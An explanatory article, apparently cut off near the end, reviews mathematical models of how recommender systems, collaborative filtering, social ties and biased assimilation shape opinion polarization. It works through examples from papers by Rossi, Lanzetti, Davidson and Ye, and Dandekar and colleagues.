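# How collaborative filtering, social ties and shared interests alter a recommender's effect on opinions

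## Opinions, recommender systems and the influence of other users

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, posts or people to show each user of an online service. Shops use recommenders to suggest products, video sites to choose the next film, and social networks to order the posts in a feed. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), most of what people consume on such platforms now reaches them through a recommendation. Some of that content concerns politics or other contested matters, so researchers ask whether recommenders also change what people think.

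In mathematical work on this question, an opinion is a number (or a list of numbers) showing how far a person favours one side of an issue or likes an item. A common scale runs from −1 (firmly against) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (firmly in favour). *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how opinions change when people encounter each other's views, and also lists yes-or-no answers, five-point survey answers and star ratings as formats for opinions.

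A recommender and its user form a closed loop in which recommendations change the user and the user's reactions change later recommendations. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled this loop for a single news reader and found that personalised suggestions, combined with the reader's preference for articles that match their views, tend to make the reader's opinion more extreme. Real services bring other people into the loop at several points, which may strengthen, weaken or redirect its effect on opinions.

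### Recommending from other people's behaviour

Most recommenders estimate how likely a user is to click, buy or like each candidate item, then show the items with the highest scores. A content-based system bases the estimate on features of the item, such as a film's genre or director, while collaborative filtering uses the recorded behaviour of many users. The handbook chapter *Trust your neighbors* (Nikolakopoulos, Ning and colleagues, 2021) describes two classic versions of collaborative filtering. User-based filtering looks for people with similar records, and item-based filtering looks for items that drew similar reactions.

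Suppose four people rate four articles about a proposed road toll, with +1 for a like and −1 for a dislike. Ana has not yet seen Article 4.

| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | −1 | ? |
| Ben | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Chloe | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dev | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A simple similarity score for two people is the number of articles they agree on minus the number they disagree on, all divided by the number both rated. Ana and Ben agree on all three articles, so their score is 1. Ana and Chloe agree on two of three, so theirs is 1/3, and Ana and Dev disagree on all three, so theirs is −1. User-based prediction averages the ratings of Ana's nearest neighbours, weighted by their similarity to her. With Ben and Chloe as neighbours, Ana's predicted rating of Article 4 is (1 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1)) ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.5.

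The item-based version compares columns. Ben, Chloe and Dev each gave Articles 2 and 4 the same rating, so that pair scores 1. Articles 1 and 4 match for Ben and Dev but not for Chloe, so that pair scores 1/3. Ana liked both Article 1 and Article 2, so her predicted rating for Article 4 is (1 × 1 + 1/3 × 1) ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 1. Either method would show Ana Article 4. Working systems use finer similarity measures, such as a correlation that corrects for people who rate everything highly, but the averaging step is the same.

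This arithmetic does not use the content of the articles. If Articles 1, 2 and 4 happen to argue for the toll and Article 3 against it, the software sends Ana a third article in favour. The result also depends on Ben. If Ben had disliked Article 4, the user-based prediction would have been −1 and Ana would probably never have seen the article, even though her own record was the same.

The choice between user-based and item-based filtering depends largely on how many users and items there are. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues give the example of 1,000 users, 100 items and 10,000 ratings spread evenly. On average, two users have rated only one item in common, whereas two items share ten raters. A large shop with far more customers than products therefore gets more reliable similarities by comparing items. User-based filtering, however, can make more surprising recommendations. A person who has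 watched only comedies may be matched with someone who has similar taste in comedies, and then be recommended that person's favourite film from another genre. For news, the user-based method would likewise have some chance of showing readers articles outside their usual range, depending on the users they are matched with.

Large platforms have since moved from ratings tables to learned models. One family of models gives each user and each item a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers, then predicts a score by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In the now standard "two-tower" design, one neural network produces the lists for users and another produces the lists for items. These models are still trained on the logged behaviour of many people, so Ben still affects what Ana sees, though his influence is much harder to trace than in a table of four.

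### Three ways into the loop

Ben's ratings reach Ana through shared interests, a similarity that the software infers from behaviour. The two may never have heard of each other, and Ben is not trying to influence anyone.

A social tie is a friendship or follow link through which one user's posts or choices reach another. Where a service builds the feed from the accounts a person follows, ties determine which posts can appear, and the recommender only ranks them. People tend to link to others like themselves (homophily), so these posts may lean to one side before the recommender ranks them. Some services also use a link recommender, which suggests people to befriend or follow and so changes which posts can appear.

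Friends also influence one another directly. Ben can tell Ana over dinner what he thinks of the toll, and Ana may change her opinion whatever her feed contains. A recommender can therefore affect people who don't use it. If it changes Ben's opinion and Ben talks to Ana, it has influenced Ana a little too. *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2022) argues against judging personalization by its immediate effect on each user's reading, because a change in a few people's information passes to their friends and then to friends of friends. Keijzer and Mäs also report that, in one well-known model of how cultural traits spread, letting people broadcast to all their contacts at once, instead of talking to one at a time, produced more fragmentation and isolation.

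### Three rules for direct influence

Modellers usually describe direct influence with one of a few simple rules, all decades old. *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, a 2026 paper that uses language models to simulate a social network's members, still uses these rules as baselines. To compare the rules, suppose Ana's opinion of the toll is 0.4, Ben's is 0.8 and Dev's is −0.8.

In the DeGroot model, each person repeatedly adopts a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions:

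xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j. The weights are never negative, and each person's weights add up to 1. If Ana gives herself 0.5 and each of the others 0.25, her next opinion is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.8) = 0.2.

When people repeatedly update their opinions by averaging, the group ends in full agreement if everyone keeps some weight on their own view and at least one person's influence reaches all the others, directly or through a chain. Position in the network determines whose starting view counts most. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) gives the example of three people in a row, each averaging equally over themselves and their immediate neighbours. Their final shared opinion is 3/7 of the middle person's starting view plus 2/7 of each of the others'.

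Real groups often go on disagreeing, and the Friedkin–Johnsen model allows for that by holding each person to a prejudice, a fixed starting opinion uᵢ that keeps pulling the present one back:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ uᵢ + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The weight on prejudice is λᵢ, though many authors, including Starnini and colleagues, use the same letter for the opposite quantity, openness to others. If Ana's prejudice is 0.4 and her λ is 0.5, her next opinion is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, disagreement can last for ever even in a well-connected group. The rule has support from experiments with small and medium-sized groups, which is unusual in this literature.

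Bounded confidence means that people average only with those whose opinions are close enough to their own. In the version by Hegselmann and Krause,

xᵢ(t+1) = the plain average of xⱼ(t) over everyone, i included, for whom |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap a person will tolerate. With ε = 0.5, Ben is near enough to Ana to count and Dev is not, so her next opinion is (0.4 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.6. The other two rules moved Ana towards Dev, and this one moves her away from him, although she has the same acquaintances in each case. A related version by Deffuant and Weisbuch picks one random pair at a time and moves both people part of the way towards each other. When the tolerance is small, the population settles into separate clusters. In very large simulated populations with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule produces general agreement only when ε exceeds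 about 0.5. For Hegselmann and Krause's rule the figure falls to about 0.2 if everyone has very many contacts.

Under these rules, no one can become more extreme than the most extreme opinion or prejudice already in the group, because an average always lies between the values averaged. If a model built on them produces people more extreme than any it started with, something else must be the cause, such as a stream of one-sided items from the recommender or an added psychological assumption like biased assimilation, which means giving more weight to agreeing evidence when updating an opinion.

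### Exposure, behaviour and opinion

Exposure (what a service shows a person), behaviour (what the person does in response) and opinion (what the person thinks) are distinct. Platforms log huge amounts of data on exposure and on behaviour such as clicks, purchases, likes and shares, but opinions mostly go unrecorded unless someone asks about them.

Behaviour is a poor measure of both exposure and opinion. De Pasquale and colleagues list several reasons. A missing click may mean that the user disliked the item or that the system never showed it. Items at the top of a list get clicks because of their position. Some users follow the crowd, so their likes reflect conformity more than taste. Even openly stated views can mislead. Starnini and colleagues note that people may exaggerate in public, as in a negotiation, or tone their views down when they expect disapproval. A purchase is even weaker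 evidence of opinion, since someone can buy a bestseller in order to argue against it.

A model of how exposure changes opinions needs a rule for how content affects a reader, and the plausible rules make different predictions. For example, someone at −0.5 might read a mildly critical article with a position of −0.2. Under assimilation, the principle behind all three averaging rules, the reader moves towards the article and becomes more moderate. Under distancing, the reader moves away from the article and becomes more negative. Under directional updating, the reader also becomes more negative, but because even mild criticism pushes opinion in the critical direction. An observer who saw only the reader's shift could not tell distancing from directional updating.

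According to Keijzer and Mäs, personalization gives people more contact with like-minded people and less with opponents. This increases a population's polarization in models where agreement reinforces opinions, but decreases it in models where people reject very distant views, because the encounters that would have driven people apart no longer happen.

Experiments have not settled which assumption is right. Keijzer and Mäs describe one large field experiment in which content from the other political side softened participants' feelings towards that side but did not change their political opinions. In another, participants who saw strongly opposing content became more extreme. A model that correctly predicts what people will see, click or buy therefore needs a tested account of persuasion to predict what they will believe.

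### More extreme, divided or alike

In everyday use, "polarization" covers three outcomes that can occur separately: a person becomes more extreme by moving away from neutral, a population splits into groups that agree internally and differ from each other, or everyone becomes alike. Only the first can happen to one person. Keijzer and Mäs write that only a distribution of opinions can be polarized, not an individual.

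A group of four people with opinions at −0.8, −0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 is as extreme as a group of four people all at 0.8, because the average distance from neutral is 0.8 in both. But the average gap between two members is about 1.07 in the first group and 0 in the second. If a newcomer joins the second group at 0.2 and drifts to 0.8, the newcomer becomes more extreme while the group becomes more alike. A study that follows individual users could therefore report radicalization while a study of the whole group could report convergence, and both would be correct.

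Opinions can also split to different degrees. Starnini and colleagues distinguish fragmentation, in which several clusters form at any distance from one another, from polarization, for which the clearest case is two equal camps at opposite ends of the scale. Researchers agree that polarization is highest in that case and lowest at consensus, but they have no standard way to rank the distributions in between, so two papers that both report a rise in polarization may be describing different changes.

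People may become alike in what they consume without becoming alike in what they think. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) measure separately how far users' average consumption differs from one another's and how varied each user's own consumption is. They simulated users who each had a favourite genre and chose one new item per round, with help from one of several recommenders. Recommenders that relied on past consumption weakened the filter bubble by the paper's measure, but only because they drew users' averages together around the same popular items. They hardly widened what any individual consumed. Each simulated user's favourite genre stayed fixed throughout, so only their consumption converged.

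## One user and one recommender: Rossi, Polderman and Frasca's model

Rossi and colleagues describe one reader who follows one issue through a news aggregator, a site that collects articles from many outlets. The reader's opinion x lies between −1 and 1. Each article has a position s of either −1 or +1, one for each side of the issue. At each step the software shows one article, the reader's opinion changes, and the reader either clicks on the headline or ignores it.

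### The reader

The opinion follows the rule

x(t+1) = p·u + m·x(t) + r·s(t)

Here u is the reader's prejudice, which is also the starting opinion. The weights p on the prejudice, m on the present opinion (memory) and r on the recommended article are never negative and add up to 1. This is close to the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, with an article in place of the neighbours. Suppose p = 0.15, m = 0.70, r = 0.15 and u = 0.30, so the reader mildly favours the road toll. One pro-toll article moves the reader from 0.30 to 0.045 + 0.21 + 0.15 = 0.405. One anti-toll article would instead move the reader to 0.105.

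The model represents confirmation bias by setting the probability of a click to ½ + ½·x·s. A reader with opinion 0.30 clicks on a pro-toll headline with probability 0.65 and on an anti-toll headline with probability 0.35. A neutral reader clicks on either kind with probability ½, and a reader with opinion 1 clicks on every pro-toll headline and no anti-toll ones.

In the model, a headline changes the reader's opinion by the same amount whether or not the reader opens the article. Rossi and colleagues chose this deliberately. Because the reader absorbs both sides equally, a balanced supply of articles would leave no slant, so any slant must come from the recommender's selection. They argue that counting only the opened articles would make the bias stronger.

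The evidence for this part of the model is indirect. Rossi and colleagues cite psychological work on how people form opinions from superficial cues, and experiments in which people's opinions moved closer together after a discussion, which is rather different from reading a stream of headlines.

### The recommender

The software has no access to the reader's opinion. For each side, it counts the articles it has shown and the clicks they received. It begins by showing one article from each side, in random order. After that, it shows an article from the side with the higher click ratio with probability 1 − ε and from the other side with probability ε. If the ratios are equal, it chooses either side with equal probability. In most of the simulations ε is 0.05. Occasionally showing an article from the side with the lower ratio lets the software detect a change in the reader's taste.

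Early clicks can matter a great deal. For the reader at 0.30, the pro-toll side is ahead after two articles about 41% of the time and the anti-toll side about 13% of the time; otherwise they tie. If the reader has clicked on the one anti-toll article shown but not on the one pro-toll article, the software then shows anti-toll articles 95% of the time. With m = 0.70, the average distance between the reader's opinion and its new long-run level shrinks by 30% at each step, so only about 3% remains after ten steps. On average, twenty steps pass before the software tries another pro-toll article. By then the reader probably opposes the toll and is more likely to ignore the article than to click on it.

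Such a lead can still reverse. In one simulation with the same settings, anti-toll articles dominated the early steps and pro-toll articles dominated the rest.

### Two long-run opinions

As long as one side keeps its lead, the long-run average is easy to derive. If the pro-toll side leads, the average position of the articles shown is (1 − ε) × (+1) + ε × (−1) = 1 − 2ε. The opinion stops moving, on average, when

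x = p·u + m·x + r(1 − 2ε)

Because 1 − m = p + r, the solution is

x₊ = [p·u + r(1 − 2ε)] / (p + r)

If the anti-toll side leads, the same steps give

x₋ = [p·u − r(1 − 2ε)] / (p + r)

Memory affects how quickly the reader reaches these levels, but the levels themselves depend on the prejudice, ε and the ratio of p to r.

For the reader in the example, x₊ = (0.045 + 0.135) ÷ 0.30 = 0.60 and x₋ = (0.045 − 0.135) ÷ 0.30 = −0.30. If the software chose sides at random (ε = 0.5), the articles would be neutral on average and the opinion would settle around 0.15, halfway between the prejudice and zero.

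The opinion keeps fluctuating around these averages. An unbroken run of pro-toll articles raises the reader's opinion to 0.65, and a single anti-toll article then lowers it to 0.35. Rossi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of 21 prejudices between −1 and 1, and the time-averaged opinions clustered around the values given by the two formulas.

The click rates follow from the opinions. With the pro-toll side in the lead, the long-run rate is

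(1 − ε)(½ + ½x₊) + ε(½ − ½x₊) = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)x₊

which is 0.77 in the example. With the anti-toll side in the lead it is ½ − ½(1 − 2ε)x₋, or 0.635. Random recommendations earn 0.50.

In the anti-toll case, the reader moves from 0.30 to −0.30, which is equally extreme but on the other side of the issue. The software also does worse than it could have, since the pro-toll side would have yielded 0.77. Its click data don't reveal the mistake, because the reader's opinion has moved toward the articles and anti-toll headlines now get more clicks.

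### When either side can win

A side can keep its lead only if the opinion it produces favours it. While the pro-toll side leads, the click ratio for pro-toll articles approaches ½ + ½x₊ and the ratio for anti-toll articles approaches ½ − ½x₊. The difference between them is x₊, so the lead lasts only if x₊ is positive, which means

u > −(r/p)(1 − 2ε)

By the same argument, the anti-toll side can keep a lead only if u < (r/p)(1 − 2ε). Either side can keep a lead when the prejudice lies between these two limits.

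In the example the limits are −0.9 and 0.9, so even a strongly committed reader could end up on the other side. With p = 0.20 and r = 0.10 the limits narrow to −0.45 and 0.45, and a reader who starts at 0.6 should always end up with a pro-toll majority. This argument relies on averages, so it does not rule out an exceptional run, but the simulations matched it closely.

According to the formulas, if the side the reader already favours takes the lead, the reader's long-run opinion is more extreme than the prejudice whenever the prejudice is weaker than 1 − 2ε (0.9 in the example). If the other side takes the lead, the long-run opinion in the example is more extreme only when the prejudice is weaker than 0.30. In the simulations, a large majority of runs ended with an opinion more extreme than the prejudice.

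### Clicks against distortion

Rossi and colleagues define opinion distortion as the difference between the long-run opinion under personalized recommendations and the one under random recommendations. Its size is r(1 − 2ε)/(p + r), which is 0.45 in the example. Raising ε reduces the distortion, but it also reduces the number of clicks. For the same reader, the formulas give these values:

| ε | Opinion, pro-toll lead | Click rate | Opinion, anti-toll lead | Click rate |
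|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.30 | 0.635 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.675 | −0.20 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.525 |
| 0.50 (random) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Once ε passes 0.35, the anti-toll side can no longer keep a lead with this reader.

For a reader with no prejudice either way, the clicks gained over random recommendation are proportional to the square of the distortion, so halving the distortion removes three quarters of the extra clicks. In general, Rossi and colleagues show that the relation between distortion and extra clicks depends only on the reader's weights and prejudice. Changing ε moves the platform along a fixed curve, so the platform cannot use this kind of recommender to keep the extra clicks while eliminating the distortion.

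De Pasquale and colleagues found a similar effect in a simpler model of two groups of users whose opinions differ slightly at the start. When the simulated recommender always showed content that matched each user's current opinion, users' opinions moved to the extremes and the gap between the groups widened. When it occasionally showed content that differed from the user's opinion, opinions stayed away from the extremes and the gap widened less.

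The figure of 0.45 is measured against a reader who gets balanced articles, whose opinion becomes more moderate than their prejudice. The pro-toll outcome is 0.30 away from the prejudice itself. The benefit of a higher ε depends on the averaging rule. Under distancing, extra articles from the other side could make the reader more extreme.

### What the model leaves out

Rossi and colleagues name two limitations. Their recommender could not use social ties or shared interests, and only recommendations changed the reader's opinion. They note that research on Facebook attributed more of the filtering of political content to users' friends than to the ranking software.

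Both omissions could change the result. A recommender that could use similar readers' clicks would not have to judge a newcomer from two headlines, so one unlucky click would probably matter less. It might also assign the newcomer to a side before seeing any of their clicks. Friends would add another term to the opinion rule, which could hold the reader back or push the reader further. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) extends Rossi's single-user loop to a network of people who influence one another.

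Some later models make a smaller change and include many users with no social ties. Even then, a population can behave quite differently from a single user.

### A stable population of changing people

*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) applies the same opinion rule to a large population. Everyone has the same p, m and r, but each person has a different prejudice. Recommended items can take any position on the scale. Every T steps, the software recommends a new item drawn at random from a fixed pool. At all other steps, it repeats the past recommendation that got the best response from the user. Users respond better to items closer to their own opinion.

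The clearest case is the one in which the software never tries anything new after its first random choice. Each user then settles at

[p/(p + r)] × prejudice + [r/(p + r)] × first recommendation

Suppose that prejudice has no weight (p = 0), that 500 of 1,000 readers start at −0.5 and the other 500 at 0.5, and that the pool of articles has the same even split. Each reader ends up at the position of their first article. About 250 readers cross over in each direction, so a survey would still show about 500 on each side, even though about half of the readers had changed sides.

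Lanzetti and colleagues prove the general version for bell-shaped distributions. As the weight on prejudice goes to zero, the distribution of opinions ends up as it began, but the average squared change in an individual's opinion approaches twice the variance of the original distribution, which is the average squared difference between the original opinions of two people picked at random.

The result depends partly on prejudice having little weight. If p equals r, as in Rossi's example, each person ends up halfway between their prejudice and their first recommendation, and the spread of opinions narrows by about 29%, which a survey could detect. In simulations with little weight on prejudice, the settings that moved individuals most tended to change the distribution of opinions least. This pattern weakened as the weight on prejudice rose.

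The other condition is that the pool of content resembles the population. In another simulation, 5,000 users started with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the recommendations came from a bell curve centred on 0. After 50 steps the whole distribution had shifted towards the recommendations, and most users' opinions were lower than at the start. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, summarize the work of Lanzetti and colleagues as finding that the recommender left the distribution unchanged, but that result holds only under these conditions.

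If the software explores at every step by making a new random recommendation, each user averages over many of them. If prejudice also has little weight, the distribution of the population's opinions tends towards a single bell shape, even when the content is split into two opposing camps.

Users don't affect each other in this model. Lanzetti and colleagues leave collaborative filtering to future work and argue that any interaction between users happens through the recommender. That is reasonable for strangers on a video site, but it leaves out friends who talk offline.

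### Everyone's likes in one score

In Davidson and Ye's model, users do affect one another, through popularity. The model represents an endless video feed with 500 users and 1,000 steps. The content comes in k stances spaced evenly from −1 to 1. At each step a user watches some fraction w of the recommended video, and then likes it, dislikes it or does neither. The opinion rule in the main simulations is

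x(t+1) = 0.1·x(0) + 0.9·[w·c + (1 − w)·x(t)]

where c is the stance of the video. The fraction watched depends on agreement. A user at 0.5 watches 73% of a video at 0.4 but only 27% of a video at −0.4. Users therefore give more weight to agreeing content when they update, whereas Rossi's reader absorbs every headline equally.

The recommender scores each stance for each user as

(1 − ω) × (the user's own record with that stance) + ω × (that stance's share of everyone's recent likes)

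and usually picks a stance with a high score. The first part works much like Rossi's click counts. The second part, which Davidson and Ye call virality-based filtering, is the same for every user, so a like from one person slightly raises the chance that all the others will see the same stance.

Davidson and Ye measure polarization as the average distance from the population's mean opinion, and radicalization as the average squared opinion. They start from two populations, one clustered around neutral and one already split into two camps. With 11 stances and ω below 0.5, both measures rose, and far more in the population that started near neutral. With ω above 0.5, both fell substantially. One mild or neutral stance appeared to go viral, and opinions gathered around it.

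The number of stances also mattered in these simulations, which gave equal weight to the user's own record and to popularity. With only the two extremes available, as in Rossi's model, users liked and watched over 90% of what the software showed them, and opinions moved strongly to both ends. Adding a single neutral stance drew most users towards the middle instead, because the neutral content went viral. With about 11 or more stances, most users could find content close to their starting opinion, and the distribution of opinions changed little. Rossi's finding that personalization makes opinions more extreme may therefore depend a good deal on the assumption that every article takes an extreme position.

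The moderating effect of popularity depends on several assumptions. Both starting populations had an average opinion of zero, so users naturally gathered around neutral content. A population with an average of 0.5 would probably gather somewhere else. Users are also very tolerant. By the model's formula, someone at 0.5 likes a neutral video about 97% of the time. And because everyone watches exactly half of any neutral video, a user who is shown only neutral videos eventually holds an opinion about 18% as strong as at the start, or near 0.09 for someone who began at 0.5. Davidson and Ye, in *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System*, a conference summary of the same work, add that they would expect a radicalized population to form if extreme content went viral, although this never happened in their simulations.

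The weight on prejudice, meaning a person's starting opinion, can change the direction of the result. In the main simulations, the neutral population became more polarized and more radicalized as the software relied more heavily on the highest scores. When Davidson and Ye repeated the simulations with a weight of 0.8 on the starting opinion instead of 0.1, both populations became less polarized and less radicalized at every setting. The weight that real people give to their starting opinions therefore matters a great deal, and simulations cannot measure it.

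Virality-based filtering is a crude form of collaborative filtering, because it pools everyone's likes regardless of which users are similar. Davidson and Ye say this is probably why only one item at a time could go viral whenever there were more than two stances. They suggest that a recommender that grouped similar users might let different content go viral in different groups. The population might then gather around several points instead of one.

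### Learning about one user from another

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, a thesis (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025), comes closer to modelling shared interests. Its recommender describes each user by a short list of attributes and uses every user's reactions to learn a single set of weights for converting attributes into preferences. Suppose users 1, 2 and 3 have attributes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.9, 0.1). The predicted preference of user 3 for any item is then 0.9 times the prediction for user 1 plus 0.1 times the prediction for user 2. If the recommender predicts 0.8 for user 1 and 0 for user 2, it predicts 0.72 for user 3, even if user 3 has never reacted to anything like that item.

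Preferences in the thesis are lists of numbers, and each recommendation pulls the user's preferences towards the attributes of the recommended item. The software wrongly treats preferences as fixed. With one user, if the software only weakly favours the items it rates highest, preferences end up at the same point wherever they started. If it favours them strongly, there can be several end points, and the starting preferences help determine which one the user reaches.

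With several users, the shared weights transmit influence between people who have no contact. In a simulation with the three users above, users 1 and 3 ended up with identical long-run preferences. When user 3's attributes were (0.1, 0.9) instead, user 3 ended up with the same preferences as user 2. The platform's description of a user therefore helped determine that user's preferences.

How often people use the service matters too. In another simulation, user 3 had attributes (0.99, 0.01), almost the same as user 1's. When user 3 made only 2% of the visits, the software treated the two alike. When each made 49% of the visits, it had enough data to tell them apart and gave them different recommendations, and their preferences diverged. This suggests that people who rarely use the service are the most exposed to the influence of frequent users with similar attributes.

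Lankireddy and colleagues also simulated 100 users with random starting preferences. When the users' attributes were randomly generated, around 70 users came to share the same favourite item. All 100 did when the attributes met a condition that allows the software to learn everyone's preferences accurately, however many users there are. A platform can meet this condition by adding a constant 1 to every user's list of attributes. The software's task became easier because the users had become alike, so accurate predictions are not evidence that a recommender has not changed its users' preferences.

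The thesis is about products such as music and films, and its model leaves out prejudice, so nothing pulls users back to their starting opinions, although each recommendation changes them less over time. Influences such as family, past experience and party loyalty usually help keep political opinions in place, so the model probably exaggerates how similar a recommender could make people's beliefs. Users would still influence each other if the model included prejudice, because the software uses one person's reactions to choose what another person sees.

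## Recommending books from other readers' collections: Dandekar, Goel and Lee's model

In Lankireddy's simulations, strangers influence one another because the software learns a single set of weights from all of them. Recommenders can also connect strangers through the things they own. *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2013) analyses three recommenders that choose a book for a reader by following chains of shared ownership through other readers' collections. It also has a separate model of friends who influence one another directly. Both models include biased people, but neither combines recommendations with friendships.

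Opinions in this model run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. Halving an opinion on the −1 to 1 scale and adding 0.5 converts it to this scale, so Ana's 0.4 on the road toll becomes 0.7.

### Friends who favour agreeing views

The model of friends adds biased assimilation to the DeGroot model. An opinion of x counts as x units of support for one side and 1 − x units for the other, so Ben, at 0.9, offers Ana 0.9 units in favour of the toll and 0.1 against. Ana multiplies all the support in favour by xᵇ and all the support against by (1 − x)ᵇ, where x is her own opinion and b is her bias. Her next opinion is

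x(t+1) = [w·x + xᵇ·s] / [w + xᵇ·s + (1 − x)ᵇ·(d − s)]

Here w is the weight she gives her own opinion, d is the total weight she gives her friends' opinions, and s is the weighted sum of those opinions. When b = 0, the rule reduces to DeGroot averaging.

Suppose Ana, at 0.7, gives herself a weight of 2 and gives Ben (0.9) and Dev (0.1) a weight of 1 each. DeGroot averaging moves her to 0.6. With b = 1 she stays at 0.7, and with b = 2 she moves to 0.73, even though Ben's and Dev's views average to a neutral 0.5. Xia, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of a Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics Model with Biased Assimilation*, show that in general, when friends' views balance, a person moves towards neutral if b is below 1 and away from it if b is above 1.

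The rule is meant to reproduce experiments that Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979, in which people with opposing views became more extreme after seeing the same inconclusive evidence. If a person's surroundings always offer 60% support for the toll and b = 2, anyone who starts above 0.4 ends at 1 and anyone below 0.4 ends at 0. With b = 0.5, everyone ends at about 0.69.

Those experiments were about evidence on an issue, whereas the model treats friends' opinions as the evidence. The size of b in real friendships is also unknown. Dandekar and colleagues proposed experiments on how homophily and bias together affect whether people polarize in an earlier version of the paper, *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012).

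### Averaging and disagreement across ties

Dandekar and colleagues measure disagreement by squaring the difference between the opinions of each pair of connected people, multiplying by the strength of their tie, and adding up the results. They call a process polarizing if this total is higher at the end than at the start. They prove that a step of DeGroot averaging never raises the total, however strongly people prefer friends like themselves. The proof assumes that each tie is equally strong in both directions, and it also covers people who never change their minds.

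The theorem is about disagreement between friends, which can fall while disagreement in the whole population rises. Suppose two prominent people, with opinions 1 and 0, are friends with each other, and each has ten other friends with opinion 0.5. At each step, everyone moves to the average of their own opinion and their friends' opinions. After one step, the first person's ten friends are at 0.75, the second person's ten are at 0.25, and the two prominent people are both at 0.5. The sum of squared differences between friends has fallen from 6 to 1.25, but the same sum over all pairs of people has risen from 11 to 27.5. The rise is temporary, because repeated averaging later brings everyone's opinions together in this network.

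### Two groups with few ties between them

To see what bias adds, Dandekar and colleagues analyse two groups of equal size. Each person has h times as many friends in their own group as in the other, and h, the degree of homophily, is greater than 1. Everyone in one group starts at the same opinion above 0.5, and everyone in the other starts equally far below it. People give no weight to their own opinion except through the bias. The long-run result depends on b and h:

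| Bias | Long-run opinions |
|---|---|
| b at least 1 | One group reaches 1 and the other reaches 0 |
| b below 1 but above 2/(h+1) | The groups settle at two fixed opinions, equally far from 0.5 |
| b below 2/(h+1) | Both groups reach 0.5 |

The thresholds follow from the odds, x/(1 − x), of a person in the group above 0.5. At each step the new odds are

(x/(1 − x))ᵇ × [h·x + (1 − x)] / [h·(1 − x) + x]

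The fraction on the right is the support among friends divided by the opposition. It is greater than 1 because most friends are in the same group, so with b = 1 the odds grow at every step and the opinion goes to 1, even if h is only slightly above 1. When both groups are close to 0.5, each step multiplies their distance from neutral by about b + (h − 1)/(h + 1), which is greater than 1 only if b is above 2/(h + 1).

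Suppose b = 0.5. If people have twice as many friends inside their group as outside, the threshold is 0.67 and the groups come to agree. If they have four times as many, the threshold is 0.4 and the groups settle at about 0.87 and 0.13. Groups that started at 0.7 and 0.3 therefore move apart, while groups that started at 0.95 and 0.05 move closer. Dandekar and colleagues conclude that homophily cannot polarize people without biased assimilation, but in their model it decides whether moderately biased people come to agree.

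The two milder outcomes in the table depend on an exactly balanced start. Xia and colleagues prove that agreement at 0.5 is unstable for any b above 0. For example, with h = 2 and b = 0.5, groups that start at 0.70 and 0.30 meet at 0.5. If the second group starts at 0.32, both groups are near 0.9 after ten steps and keep moving towards 1. The split at 0.87 and 0.13 is also unstable, because a small shift of both groups in the same direction grows by about 6% per step.

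Full polarization is more stable. Xia and colleagues prove that if b is at least 1, two groups with opinions at 0 and 1 return to those opinions after a small disturbance. Dandekar and colleagues show that groups can polarize even if their members start with different opinions. When b is at least 1 and h = 4, this happens if everyone in one group starts above 0.625 and everyone in the other starts below 0.375. In simulations by Xia and colleagues with random starting opinions, many kinds of network polarized when b was much larger than 1, but chains and star-shaped networks did not.

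A group that starts on one side of the issue doesn't split. If everyone starts at 0.6 with b = 0.5, each step raises the odds to the power 1.5, and the whole group is at 0.96 after five steps. *Dynamics of Opinions with Social Biases* (2018) proves that groups starting on one side move to that extreme even when ties are one-way or change over time. By the measure of disagreement across ties, such a group has not polarized, although all its members have become extreme. This model, like Lankireddy's, leaves out prejudice, so it probably overstates how far like-minded friends push one another.

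### Walking from reader to reader

The recommender model has many readers and equal numbers of red and blue books. A reader's opinion x is the share of red books in their collection. Red books might favour the toll and blue ones oppose it, but the software uses only records of who owns which books, not the colours.

All three recommenders use random walks through those records. A walk starts at a reader, moves to a random book that the reader owns, then to a random owner of that book, and then to a random book in that owner's collection.

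- SimpleSALSA takes one such walk and recommends the book where it ends.
- SimplePPR takes a very large number of walks from the reader and recommends the book where most of them end.
- SimpleICF picks one of the reader's books at random, takes a very large number of walks from that book, and recommends the book where most of those end.

SimpleICF is a version of item-based collaborative filtering because it treats two books as similar when the same people own both. The other two are simplified forms of SALSA and Personalized PageRank, established methods for ranking linked items.

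An unbiased reader accepts red and blue recommendations at the same rate. A biased reader accepts a red book with probability x and a blue one with probability 1 − x, which on this scale matches the click probability in Rossi's model. This is confirmation bias because it affects which books people choose to take, although Dandekar and colleagues treat it as the b = 1 case of their rule for friends.

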